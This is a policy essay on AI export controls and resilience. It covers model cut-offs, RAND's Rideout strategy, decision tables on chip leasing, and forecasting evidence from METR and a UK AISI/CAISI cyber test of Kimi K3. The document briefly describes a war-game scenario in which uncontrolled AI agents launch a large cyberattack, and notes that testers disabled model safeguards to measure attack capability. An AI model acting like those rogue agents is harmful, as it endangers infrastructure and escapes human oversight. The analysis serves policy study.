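The simplest remedy is advance notice, but it has the same drawback as with rented chips. Thirty days' notice would give a hospital time to move to another model, but it would also let an attacker keep using the model for those thirty days. A supplier could offer notice only to customers it has identified and judged low-risk, and keep the right to cut off everyone else immediately.

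Private contracts can do only part of this. Spencer Fane recommends clauses on refunds, help with moving to another model, and prompt warning of any government order. These clauses divide the loss between supplier and customer, but they do not bind the Commerce Department. In June, a supplier that passed on the news immediately could have given its customers about 90 minutes' warning.

Narrower triggers would reduce the number of cut-offs. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of safeguard failures. The scale is based on how much more a failure lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of harmful task it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the government agreed to act only above a certain score, partners could plan around a known threshold.

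By Anthropic's account, the June case would have scored low on the first test, because other public models could do the same things. That supports using the scale, but it is also a reason for caution, because the companies designing the scale would benefit from a high threshold. Officials would need to test the failures themselves. They would also need an exception for dangers the scale's designers had not foreseen, and partners would worry about how Washington might use that exception.

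A treaty could penalize breaking a promise without ruling it out. In the table, the absolute promise leaves Washington 35 points worse off in the superweapon world. Suppose Washington would gain only 5 points by cutting partners off over a false alarm. If it lost 15 points in compensation and reduced cooperation for a breach, it would keep its word in the false alarm and break it in the emergency, which is roughly what both sides should want.

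Some partners could impose such a penalty. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that partners in the chip supply chain use that position in negotiations, as the Netherlands could with its chipmaking machines and Taiwan with its factories. A small country with nothing that Washington needs would have to join a coalition or settle for a weaker promise. The penalty would also fail to deter a president who wrongly believed there was an emergency.

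Verified customer tiers address the June order's lack of selectivity most directly. The supplier checks who its customers are in advance, so a cut-off can apply only to some groups. The Commerce Department improvised a version of this in its letter of 26 June, which exempted organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department could therefore identify users it trusted, but doing so took two weeks and it started with Americans. G7 leaders had discussed access through trusted partners on 17 June, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

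If such a list had existed on 12 June, ENISA and the hospitals could have stayed connected while officials investigated. Woodward and Rogoyski would give priority to allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure, and teams that respond to attacks. Verification is imperfect because attackers can use ordinary commercial accounts or stolen ones. A government list would also do little for the small businesses that most need uninterrupted service and are least likely to be on it.

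Tiers create political problems too. The Diffusion Rule angered the Baltic states by ranking them below their neighbours, and a list of trusted AI customers could anger the countries left off it. Washington could also demand concessions for a place on the list, as it did when it got the Emirates to give up dealings with China. A selective cut-off spares American users, so it does less harm at home. That makes the threat more credible against a rival, but it might also tempt officials to use it more often against a partner.

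## RAND's Rideout strategy: making second place survivable

Quotas, leases, licences and cut-offs are all meant to control who uses American chips and models, but a rival could still get ahead under any of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper published in April, sets out a plan for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever course it takes. The goal is for the United States to avoid disaster during the transition and keep as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it.

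### The race and its Cold War precedent

Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race between governments that expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Even if that expectation is wrong, a government that holds it has good reason to rush and, if it is losing, to attack the leader's AI projects while it still can.

Sprinting for AGI is also a gamble because it depends on several assumptions. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique of the RAND paper, these are that the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

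The precedent is the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Bombers parked on a few airfields were vulnerable, so in a crisis each side had a reason to launch before it lost them. Missile submarines eased that pressure because an enemy could not find and sink them all. Nikita Lalwani, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls this ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack a secure second strike. Once both sides have it, striking first is suicidal, so each side can wait fairly safely.

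The same reasoning can apply to AI. If Beijing expected an attack on American data centres to achieve little, it would have less reason to try one. Washington would have less reason to cut corners on safety or start a war to prevent a Chinese breakthrough if it expected to survive one.

Rideout is almost the reverse of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from attempting a monopoly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who also works at RAND, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas a standing threat to strike AI projects would keep both sides permanently on edge. Mazarr's plan resembles Rideout but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

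### Protection and countermeasures

The first part of Rideout is to make the "AI ecosystem" more resilient, meaning the data centres, chip factories, power supplies, models and people that AI development depends on. Mueller had described the options in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A state can intercept attacks, conceal or harden its assets, or duplicate them so that no single loss stops the work. Hardening a data centre against missiles requires very different measures from hardening software against hackers or protecting an engineer from assassins.

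Mueller acknowledges that the state pays most of the cost up front, whether or not anyone ever attacks. An attacker can also target whichever weak point is left, so a missile-proof data centre is of limited use if it depends on an unguarded substation. The United States starts in a good position because its AI industry is large and varied, but private companies own most of it and may resist measures that make them less efficient.

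The second part is to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, before they make aggression tempting to a rival. As *Analytical Evaluation Report* describes the proposal, a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses abroad, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures. The report argues that new agencies probably wouldn't speed up the response, since they often add delays and turf disputes. It also finds little support for calling the strategy "relatively low-cost".

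According to the critique, there is a contradiction here too, because Frelinger and Mueller argue that states cannot reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet want an intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications in time. The objection is fair, but mistakes do less harm under Rideout. If Washington misreads the evidence under a policy of sabotage, it may start a needless war, whereas under Rideout it wastes money on a countermeasure or develops one too late.

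Existing American conventional and nuclear forces already discourage a large attack on data centres, because nobody could carry one out anonymously. Small attacks are harder to deter because a hacker who quietly corrupts a training run may never be identified. When an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can justify it. Mueller therefore wants better ways to trace attacks as well as fewer vulnerabilities. Resilience limits the damage from cheap attacks, though it will not stop all of them.

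Beijing might also see this protection as preparation for a confrontation. Mueller answers that hardened data centres add little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new missiles would. This argument is convincing for concrete walls and spare power lines, but less so for the countermeasures, because an agency that studies how to defeat AI weapons will also learn a lot about building them.

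### A better payoff in the bad world

Controls on chip supply try to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rideout leaves the chance of a superweapon world alone and tries to make that world less disastrous. In the invented table for the Gulf state's chip order, this means raising the payoffs in the superweapon column. Suppose resilience prevents 40 percent of whatever each option loses there, measured from a perfect 100:

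| Option | Superweapon world, before | Superweapon world, after | General-purpose technology world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 80 | 88 | 30 |
| Diffuse | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Rent | 55 | 73 | 75 |

Denial gains the least because it had the smallest potential loss to reduce. Its expected value is now 30 + 58p, where p is again the chance of a superweapon world, and renting's is 75 − 2p, so the two tie at p = 0.75. Denial is now the best choice only if an official puts the chance of a superweapon above 0.75, compared with 0.64 before. Diffusion is best up to 0.31, compared with 0.21 before.

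Under minimax regret, renting's maximum regret falls from 25 to 15 and diffusion's from 80 to 48. Denial's stays at 60, so it is now the worst of the three.

Resilience costs money, but if the expense lowers every payoff by 3 points in both worlds, the ranking of the options stays the same. For an official who rents, resilience adds 18 points in the superweapon world, so the spending is worthwhile if the chance of that world is above one in six. If the same measures also prevented 3 points' worth of accidents and outages in the general-purpose world, they would be worthwhile at almost any odds of a superweapon world.

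Most of this work also needs no foreign cooperation. Washington can protect its own power grid without trusting a Malaysian operator's customer records or finding smuggled chips, and China has less reason to retaliate by withholding magnets.

### Resilience as a way to win the longer race

Jackson (2026), also at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience matters if AI proves to be a general-purpose technology. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways no designer foresaw. AI agents acting quickly inside power grids and supply chains should make such failures more common. Long-run success then depends on a country's net benefit from AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and unrest.

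Jackson considers four futures, from large net benefits to large net costs. In the middle two, a runner-up whose accidents cost just 5 percent less than the leader's can eventually overtake it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI brings each country 100 points of benefit a year and accidents cost the leader 90, leaving it 10. The runner-up starts three years later, 30 points behind, but its accidents cost 85.5, leaving it 14.5. It gains 4.5 points a year on the leader and catches up in just under seven years.

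The result depends heavily on accidents being very harmful. If the leader loses only 10 points a year to them, the runner-up saves half a point a year and needs 540 years to make up the difference. The calculation also assumes that the leader's benefits stay constant. If they grew by 5 points a year while the runner-up's did not, the runner-up would never catch up. Jackson deliberately sets aside futures in which the first country gains a massive and durable advantage, so anyone who expects a superweapon will find little reassurance in the paper.

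### Which measures pay in which world

The two papers overlap, but Rideout focuses on AI projects and military threats, while Jackson covers everyone who uses AI or depends on someone who does. The table includes the protective measures Mueller described in 2025. Its verdicts are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world |
|---|---|---|
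| *Rideout* | | |
| Harden, conceal and defend AI sites against military attack | Pays: a strike looks less useful | Mostly a cost |
| Duplicate and disperse data centres and power supplies | Pays | Pays in part: fewer outages, lower efficiency |
| Protect AI staff from violence and coercion | Pays | Pays little |
| Trace cyberattacks and sabotage to their source | Pays | Pays: criminals use the same methods |
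| Watch foreign military AI and build countermeasures | Pays if there is time to respond | Pays in part: armies still adopt AI, but slowly |
| *Jackson* | | |
| Strengthen the cybersecurity of power, water and telecoms | Pays | Pays |
| Keep manual or non-AI fallbacks | Pays | Pays |
| Limit what AI agents may do, and how fast | Pays little against a hostile state | Pays |
| Let data centres stop one customer's AI without shutting down | Pays if the threat is inside the data centre | Pays |
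| Give emergency services plans and legal powers for AI incidents | Pays | Pays |
| Prepare for disease outbreaks | Pays if AI helps to design pathogens | Pays: natural diseases remain |
| Teach people to doubt AI output and report misbehaviour | Pays in part, against propaganda | Pays |
| Settle liability and insurance for AI accidents | Pays little | Pays |
| Help workers whom AI displaces | Pays if it prevents serious unrest | Pays |

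Cybersecurity and working fallbacks are probably the best investments. They would be valuable even if AI were both powerful and easy to copy, the scenario in which Sullivan and Feldman put most weight on resilience. The value of hardening sites against missiles depends more on AI being a superweapon, although the Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites in the UAE show that an ordinary war can also threaten data centres.

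Dispersal sometimes conflicts with chip controls. Mueller suggests spreading redundant capacity among allies, which would make American AI harder to destroy in a single attack. But each new site abroad gives spies another place to steal model weights.

Measures that help whether advanced AI proves to be a superweapon or a general-purpose technology can support almost any wider strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) survey existing AI strategy documents and set out six archetypal strategies for the United States. They end with several "no-regret" steps, meant as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. The term is looser than in decision theory, where even a good backup system carries regret if nothing ever fails, because the money spent on it was wasted.

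Rideout would be incomplete as a strategy on its own. It does not settle who should receive chips, and a government that only prepared for second place would be more likely to finish there. Mazarr's plan therefore includes continued investment in AI.

### Can a state ride out a decisive lead?

The comparison with submarines is flawed because a surviving submarine can destroy cities however many submarines the enemy has, while the value of a surviving data centre depends on how far its models have fallen behind. *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes the related objection that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, in which case resilience could "merely postpone strategic irrelevance".

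The submarines may not be safe either. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it cost too much, and that no law of physics prevents its defeat. In its example, an attacker builds a missile for $1 million and the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If AI-run factories cut the interceptor's price to $500,000, a rival with equally good AI could make its missiles cheaper too, but a rival far behind could not, and would lose the spending contest.

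*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived partly because new weapons arrived too slowly to give either side a chance to overturn it completely. If the United States had had modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to use them. A sudden leap in AI could create a similar temptation.

The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody can rehearse it realistically. The target can add decoys, move launchers at random and keep its communications off any network. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the target could still smuggle bombs in or send them by underwater drone. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI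 policy think tank IAPS, agrees that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear state and might leave dozens of warheads usable. An attack that destroyed 98 percent of a 1,000-warhead arsenal would still leave 20.

Fearon's case is strong on invasion and national survival, but it doesn't cover everything a country could lose. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory. A rival could also pull ahead economically without using force, which submarines can't prevent. ThinkTankWeekly's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) summarises a RAND model in which an early lead becomes permanent dominance, because better AI brings profits that pay for still better AI.

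According to the blog critique, Frelinger and Mueller reply that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually, that organisations will be slow to use it, and that fast followers may catch up. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably come in many small steps and reach some fields well before others. These arguments rely partly on the delay between inventing a weapon and fielding it, which is shorter for cyberweapons because they need no factory.

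However, if the advantage arrives slowly and rivals can catch up, the world is already closer to the general-purpose forecast. Rideout therefore helps most in a milder superweapon world, such as the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where a rival could wreck a country's infrastructure but not disarm it. Against a true strategic monopoly, resilience might prevent almost none of the loss. The payoffs would then return to their old values, and denial would again be the best choice above the 0.64 threshold.

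Partners are in a worse position than either great power. Malaysia and the UAE can protect their power grids, but they have no nuclear weapons, so how well they ride out a rival's lead depends largely on what their allies will do for them.

### What officials do in a simulated crisis

RAND has tested how people respond to such crises in a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND selects for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group works through a crisis in two turns and advises the President on how to respond.

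*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, which at that group size would have had 60 to 96 player places in total. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

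Participants often favoured investing capital in AI, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted an agreed framework for working with the companies. But they lacked a way to judge technical claims, so they could not tell whether China's timetable was realistic, whether the American company really had AGI, or whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

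Their beliefs on that last point shaped their recommendations. People who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. This supports Frelinger and Mueller's premise that expectations of a decisive lead can themselves make a crisis more dangerous.

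The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted to identify the attacker quickly, and many thought existing capabilities were inadequate. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI systems, secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

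Participants in a later exercise about an AI-enabled biological threat also prioritized resilience, according to *Infinite Potential* (2026), ThinkTankWeekly's summary of RAND's report. Resilience is not among the main findings of *Two Moonshots*. People seem to have thought of resilience readily when facing an attack, but focused more on going faster when facing a race. If real officials behave the same way, they will neglect resilience measures while there is still time to build them.

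That inference is tentative, because RAND wrote the scenarios and different groups played them. Games are good for learning which questions people ask, what they disagree about and what they wish they had prepared. Smith and colleagues recommend them for problems whose important factors nobody yet understands. Games cannot show how likely a crisis is or whether a chosen response would have worked. The players were advising an American president, so the exercises also provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to hardened data centres or a promise of restraint. RAND plans to compare many more runs before it judges which policies are best.

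## Paying for information before committing

The players in RAND's exercises wanted facts that nobody could give them, such as whether the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead. Before it decides who gets chips, a government can try to learn such facts by testing models, hiring people who understand them and making companies report what they find. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, so information that could not change the choice has no value.

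### What a better forecast is worth

The invented Gulf state example shows how to calculate the value of information. Suppose an official thinks the superweapon world and the general-purpose technology world are equally likely. Denying the chips has an expected payoff of 55, selling them 45 and renting 65, so the official rents. If the official knew which world was coming, they would deny the chips in the superweapon world (80) and sell them in the other (90). The expected payoff would then be 85, which is 20 points more than renting, so perfect knowledge is worth 20 points.

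Without the option of renting, the official would choose denial and expect 55. With perfect knowledge, the official would still expect 85, so that knowledge would be worth 30. Hedges and information are partial substitutes, because a good hedge already limits the damage from ignorance.

Real evidence is imperfect, so suppose a study is right 80 percent of the time, whichever world is coming. If it points to a superweapon, the chance of that world rises from 50 to 80 percent, and denial is worth 70 while renting is worth 59. If it points to a general-purpose technology, the chance of a superweapon falls to 20 percent, and diffusion is worth 72 while renting is worth 71. The two findings are equally likely, so the official can expect 71 with the study, 6 more than from renting without it.

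| Accuracy of the study | Gain if renting is possible | Gain if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 6 | 16 |
| 90% | 13 | 23 |
| 100% | 20 | 30 |

If the study is 70 percent accurate, the official switches to denial when it points to a superweapon and otherwise keeps renting. At 60 percent accuracy, the official rents whatever the study finds, so there is no reason to pay for it.

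The gain also depends on what the official believed beforehand. Someone as confident as Aschenbrenner, who starts with a 90 percent chance of a superweapon, would still put it at 69 percent after an 80-percent-accurate study pointed to a general-purpose technology. That is above the 64 percent at which denial becomes the best choice, so the study is worthless to this person. Someone as confident as Graylin, who starts at 10 percent, would switch from selling to renting if the study pointed to a superweapon, but gains only 1.7 points on average because that finding is unlikely. The people arguing hardest about chip exports may therefore gain less from a study than people who are undecided.

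### Acting while the evidence comes in

A study takes time, and if the delay loses more than 6 points, the official should skip even the 80-percent-accurate one. The loss depends on what happens to the application in the meantime. If the official leaves it unanswered, the Gulf state gets no chips, which amounts to denial until the study is finished. Suppose the decision covers eight years. A two-year wait at 55 followed by six years at 71 averages 67, slightly better than renting throughout. A four-year wait averages 63, which is worse than renting.

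Renting out the chips during the study avoids most of this loss, giving an average of 69.5 with a two-year study and 68 with a four-year one. Selling the chips at the start rules out any gain from the study, because nobody can recall them when the results arrive.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which examines whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can preserve the land now and still build later, but cannot restore it after building. If the owner will learn more about the land's worth, preserving it has extra value that a comparison based only on today's estimates leaves out.

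Expecting to learn more can reverse a close decision about whether to sell or rent chips. If the chance of a superweapon is 20 percent, selling is worth 72 and renting 71, so an official who expects to learn nothing more should sell. If the official will instead learn halfway through the period whether AI is a superweapon, renting first yields an average of 71 in the first half and 88 in the second, or 79.5 overall, while selling still yields 72. Even if the official has only a study that is 80 percent accurate, renting first yields 74.7.

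The result assumes that the official will be able to change course. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for companies, which can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. In the model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable but leaves the value of full deployment unchanged. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, also cites earlier research warning that a staged decision counts as an option only if the loss is limited and a meaningful choice remains later.

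A seven-year lease is hard to reverse when the customer can train a model in three months and copy it elsewhere in minutes. Refusing the customer is also hard to reverse once it has turned to Huawei.

### Radical Optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) is the fullest proposal for gathering information and keeping options open. The essay proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. It is mainly about regulating AI companies at home, but an official deciding on chip exports would need much of the same information.

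They start from four premises:

1. There is a real possibility within ten years of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to gain its benefits and limit its risks.
3. A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
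4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock first want the government to have the power to require developers to report test results and security measures to it in confidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule under President Biden and later abandoned it. They say the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Under their proposal, companies would also publish the less sensitive information for outside researchers, and auditors would check that companies were following their own safety plans.

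Winter and Bullock would legally protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even one that breaks no law. They would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, a firm legal basis and more money. They include better security for model weights because a government loses the option of restricting a model once a rival steals it.

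They want rules that agencies can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind one of the best reasoning models. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken a new law. The remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is easier to change because a regulation sets it.

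Winter and Bullock think spending on staff matters most. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents. They also expect a well-informed government to need less drastic measures in an emergency. The order against Anthropic's models two months later fits that expectation, because officials cut off every foreign user before they knew how serious the weakness was.

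The advice to hold back for now is harder to apply to exports. A government can usually wait a year to regulate a domestic company, but if it waits to restrict chip exports, the chips will be abroad by the time it decides.

### Is almost any spending justified?

Winter and Bullock think keeping a government's options open is worth "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They reason that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being a waste, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify its cost "a thousand times over".

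A measure with a 5 percent chance of working breaks even only if success is worth 20 times its cost. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. Preventing a catastrophe could conceivably be worth that much, but a $100 billion programme would need a benefit of $2,000 trillion, many times the yearly output of the world economy.

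In the Gulf state example, research can gain the official at most 20 points, with diminishing returns. One study that is 80 percent accurate gains 6 points, and a second, completely independent one adds 4.8. Two studies of the same few models would share many of their errors, so the second would add less than that.

Higher stakes do not always raise the value of a study. Suppose each point in the superweapon world matters ten times as much as a point in the other. The official now prefers denial from the start. Even if an 80-percent-accurate study pointed to the general-purpose world, denial would still score 184 points and renting 170, so the study is now worthless because it cannot change the decision. The value of perfect knowledge would rise, but only from 20 points to 30.

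*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, raises a related objection. The argument that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Money spent this way is unavailable for present problems.

Still, governments now spend so little that the practical advice continues to apply. If one point in the table were worth $10 billion, a study that gained 6 points would be worth $60 billion, far more than any AI testing body costs. Some of the programme would also be worth its cost even if it changed no forecast, because secure weights and trained staff improve the outcome of whatever policy the government chooses, much as Rideout's resilience measures do. A finance ministry could reasonably multiply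 CAISI's budget several times while still asking which decision each new measure might change.

### Waiting too long and failing to act

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that by the time people properly understand AI's effects, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone knows much about the disease. Strong action can therefore become less worthwhile while governments wait for better evidence to justify it.

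Suppose that while the official waits for the study, China makes enough of its own chips to lower denial's payoff in the superweapon world from 80 to 60. Denial is then no longer the best choice even when the study points to a superweapon, and the gain from the study falls from 6 points to half a point. Winter and Bullock would agree that the decision is urgent, since their fourth premise is that institutions take years to build. The warning applies less to them than to governments that use research as a reason to put off deciding.

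Governments may also learn something important and do nothing about it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, but that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. If the government is only 50% likely to act on the study, the study's expected gain falls from 6 points to 3.

People who distrust regulators worry about the opposite failure. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials given new tools will start seeing reasons to use them. They reply that reports, tests and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. But information can do harm even when nobody abuses their power. If a nervous agency treats every ambiguous result as a sign of a superweapon and always refuses the chips, its expected payoff is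 55, which is 10 points lower than renting without a study.

### What forecasts can settle in time

Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets and models of when AGI will arrive. They found that forecasts had moved earlier with every method, but that the field has no track record on the main question because AGI is a single event that has not happened yet. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116.

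They trace the disagreement to three questions and ask what evidence would answer each:

- *Can present methods reach AGI?* The best evidence would come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train, and whether they can handle kinds of problem they have never met.
- *How fast will AI improve once it reaches human level?* The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI itself carries out. The laboratories hold most of the data.
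- *How fast will AI change the economy?* This may be impossible to settle gradually. Weak productivity figures fit a technology that will always spread slowly, but also one in the early stages of a boom, as electricity once was.

The third question is central to the general-purpose forecast, so officials will probably have to choose an export policy without an answer. The review is more useful for deciding when to reconsider a policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest doing so if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They do not want these signs to trigger a response automatically, because people will dispute what each one means.

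Forecasters have a record on narrower questions about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but by Todd's account it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

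Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable account of forecasts for that year. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error is concerning because a cyberweapon is one of the more likely forms of superweapon.

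Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. So far, AI's abilities have improved very fast, which fits the superweapon view, but the economy has changed slowly, which fits the general-purpose technology view. This mixed record should not move anyone far towards either view.

Some forecasts for a single year were close, but predictions looking only 16 months ahead were badly wrong. Officials who grant a seven-year lease have to judge AI much further ahead than that. The forecasting record favours one-year licences, and thresholds that officials review at least once a year.

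### Fast progress that is getting harder to measure

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

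The measurements get less certain as the tasks get longer, because few people have completed the longest tasks and METR has to estimate how long some would take people. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought that was much too low.

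*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong contributor, found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human speed were systematically wrong.

That is less of a problem for policy than it sounds. If AI can complete a project lasting several weeks once it reaches 80 hours, or two working weeks, then at METR's rate models would get there from 27 hours in five to six months, or around May 2027. A 2.3-fold error would move that date by a little over four months either way. Officials cannot say exactly when models will reach that point, but they can see that it will probably come before a two-year study ends.

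It is less clear what crossing the threshold would mean. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and notes that AI does worse on messy tasks. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this is evidence that AI cannot yet run the feedback loop alone.

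The best evidence about that loop is inside the companies. METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually deep access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Winter and Bullock propose confidential reporting to the government, which would let officials see such evidence without revealing it to other developers, provided the government could keep it secret.

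Anthropic had also set a threshold in advance. It would be met if AI progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI was plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's redacted report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. So even a numerical threshold left room for the kind of dispute that Sarma and colleagues expected.

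METR's findings are evidence of how powerful AI will become, but reveal little about how easily others can copy it or how fast businesses will adopt it. They could most directly change policy on large training runs on rented chips. If the feedback loop seemed to be starting, Washington would have good reason to stop those runs first, while letting foreign hospitals and banks keep running the models they already use.

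### Measuring the gap with Kimi K3

Whether denial preserves a lead depends on how closely rivals follow, which is easier to measure. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model's weights.

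One test gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The leading American models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 gained it in none. The other test simulated a 32-step break-in to a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached step 11.

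Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between the models is therefore smaller for an ordinary criminal than it was in these tests.

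These scores measure the gap in ability, but an export official needs to know how many months behind a model is. A British government report from March, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, allows a rough estimate. It found that the best public models could complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company. Kimi K3 got about as far in July, so if the two simulations were similarly difficult, it was perhaps four to six months behind.

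The gap also seems to be closing. Just before the Kimi K3 study came out, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI had found that open-weight models gained on closed ones in cybersecurity during 2026. But cybersecurity is only one field, and the study was preliminary.

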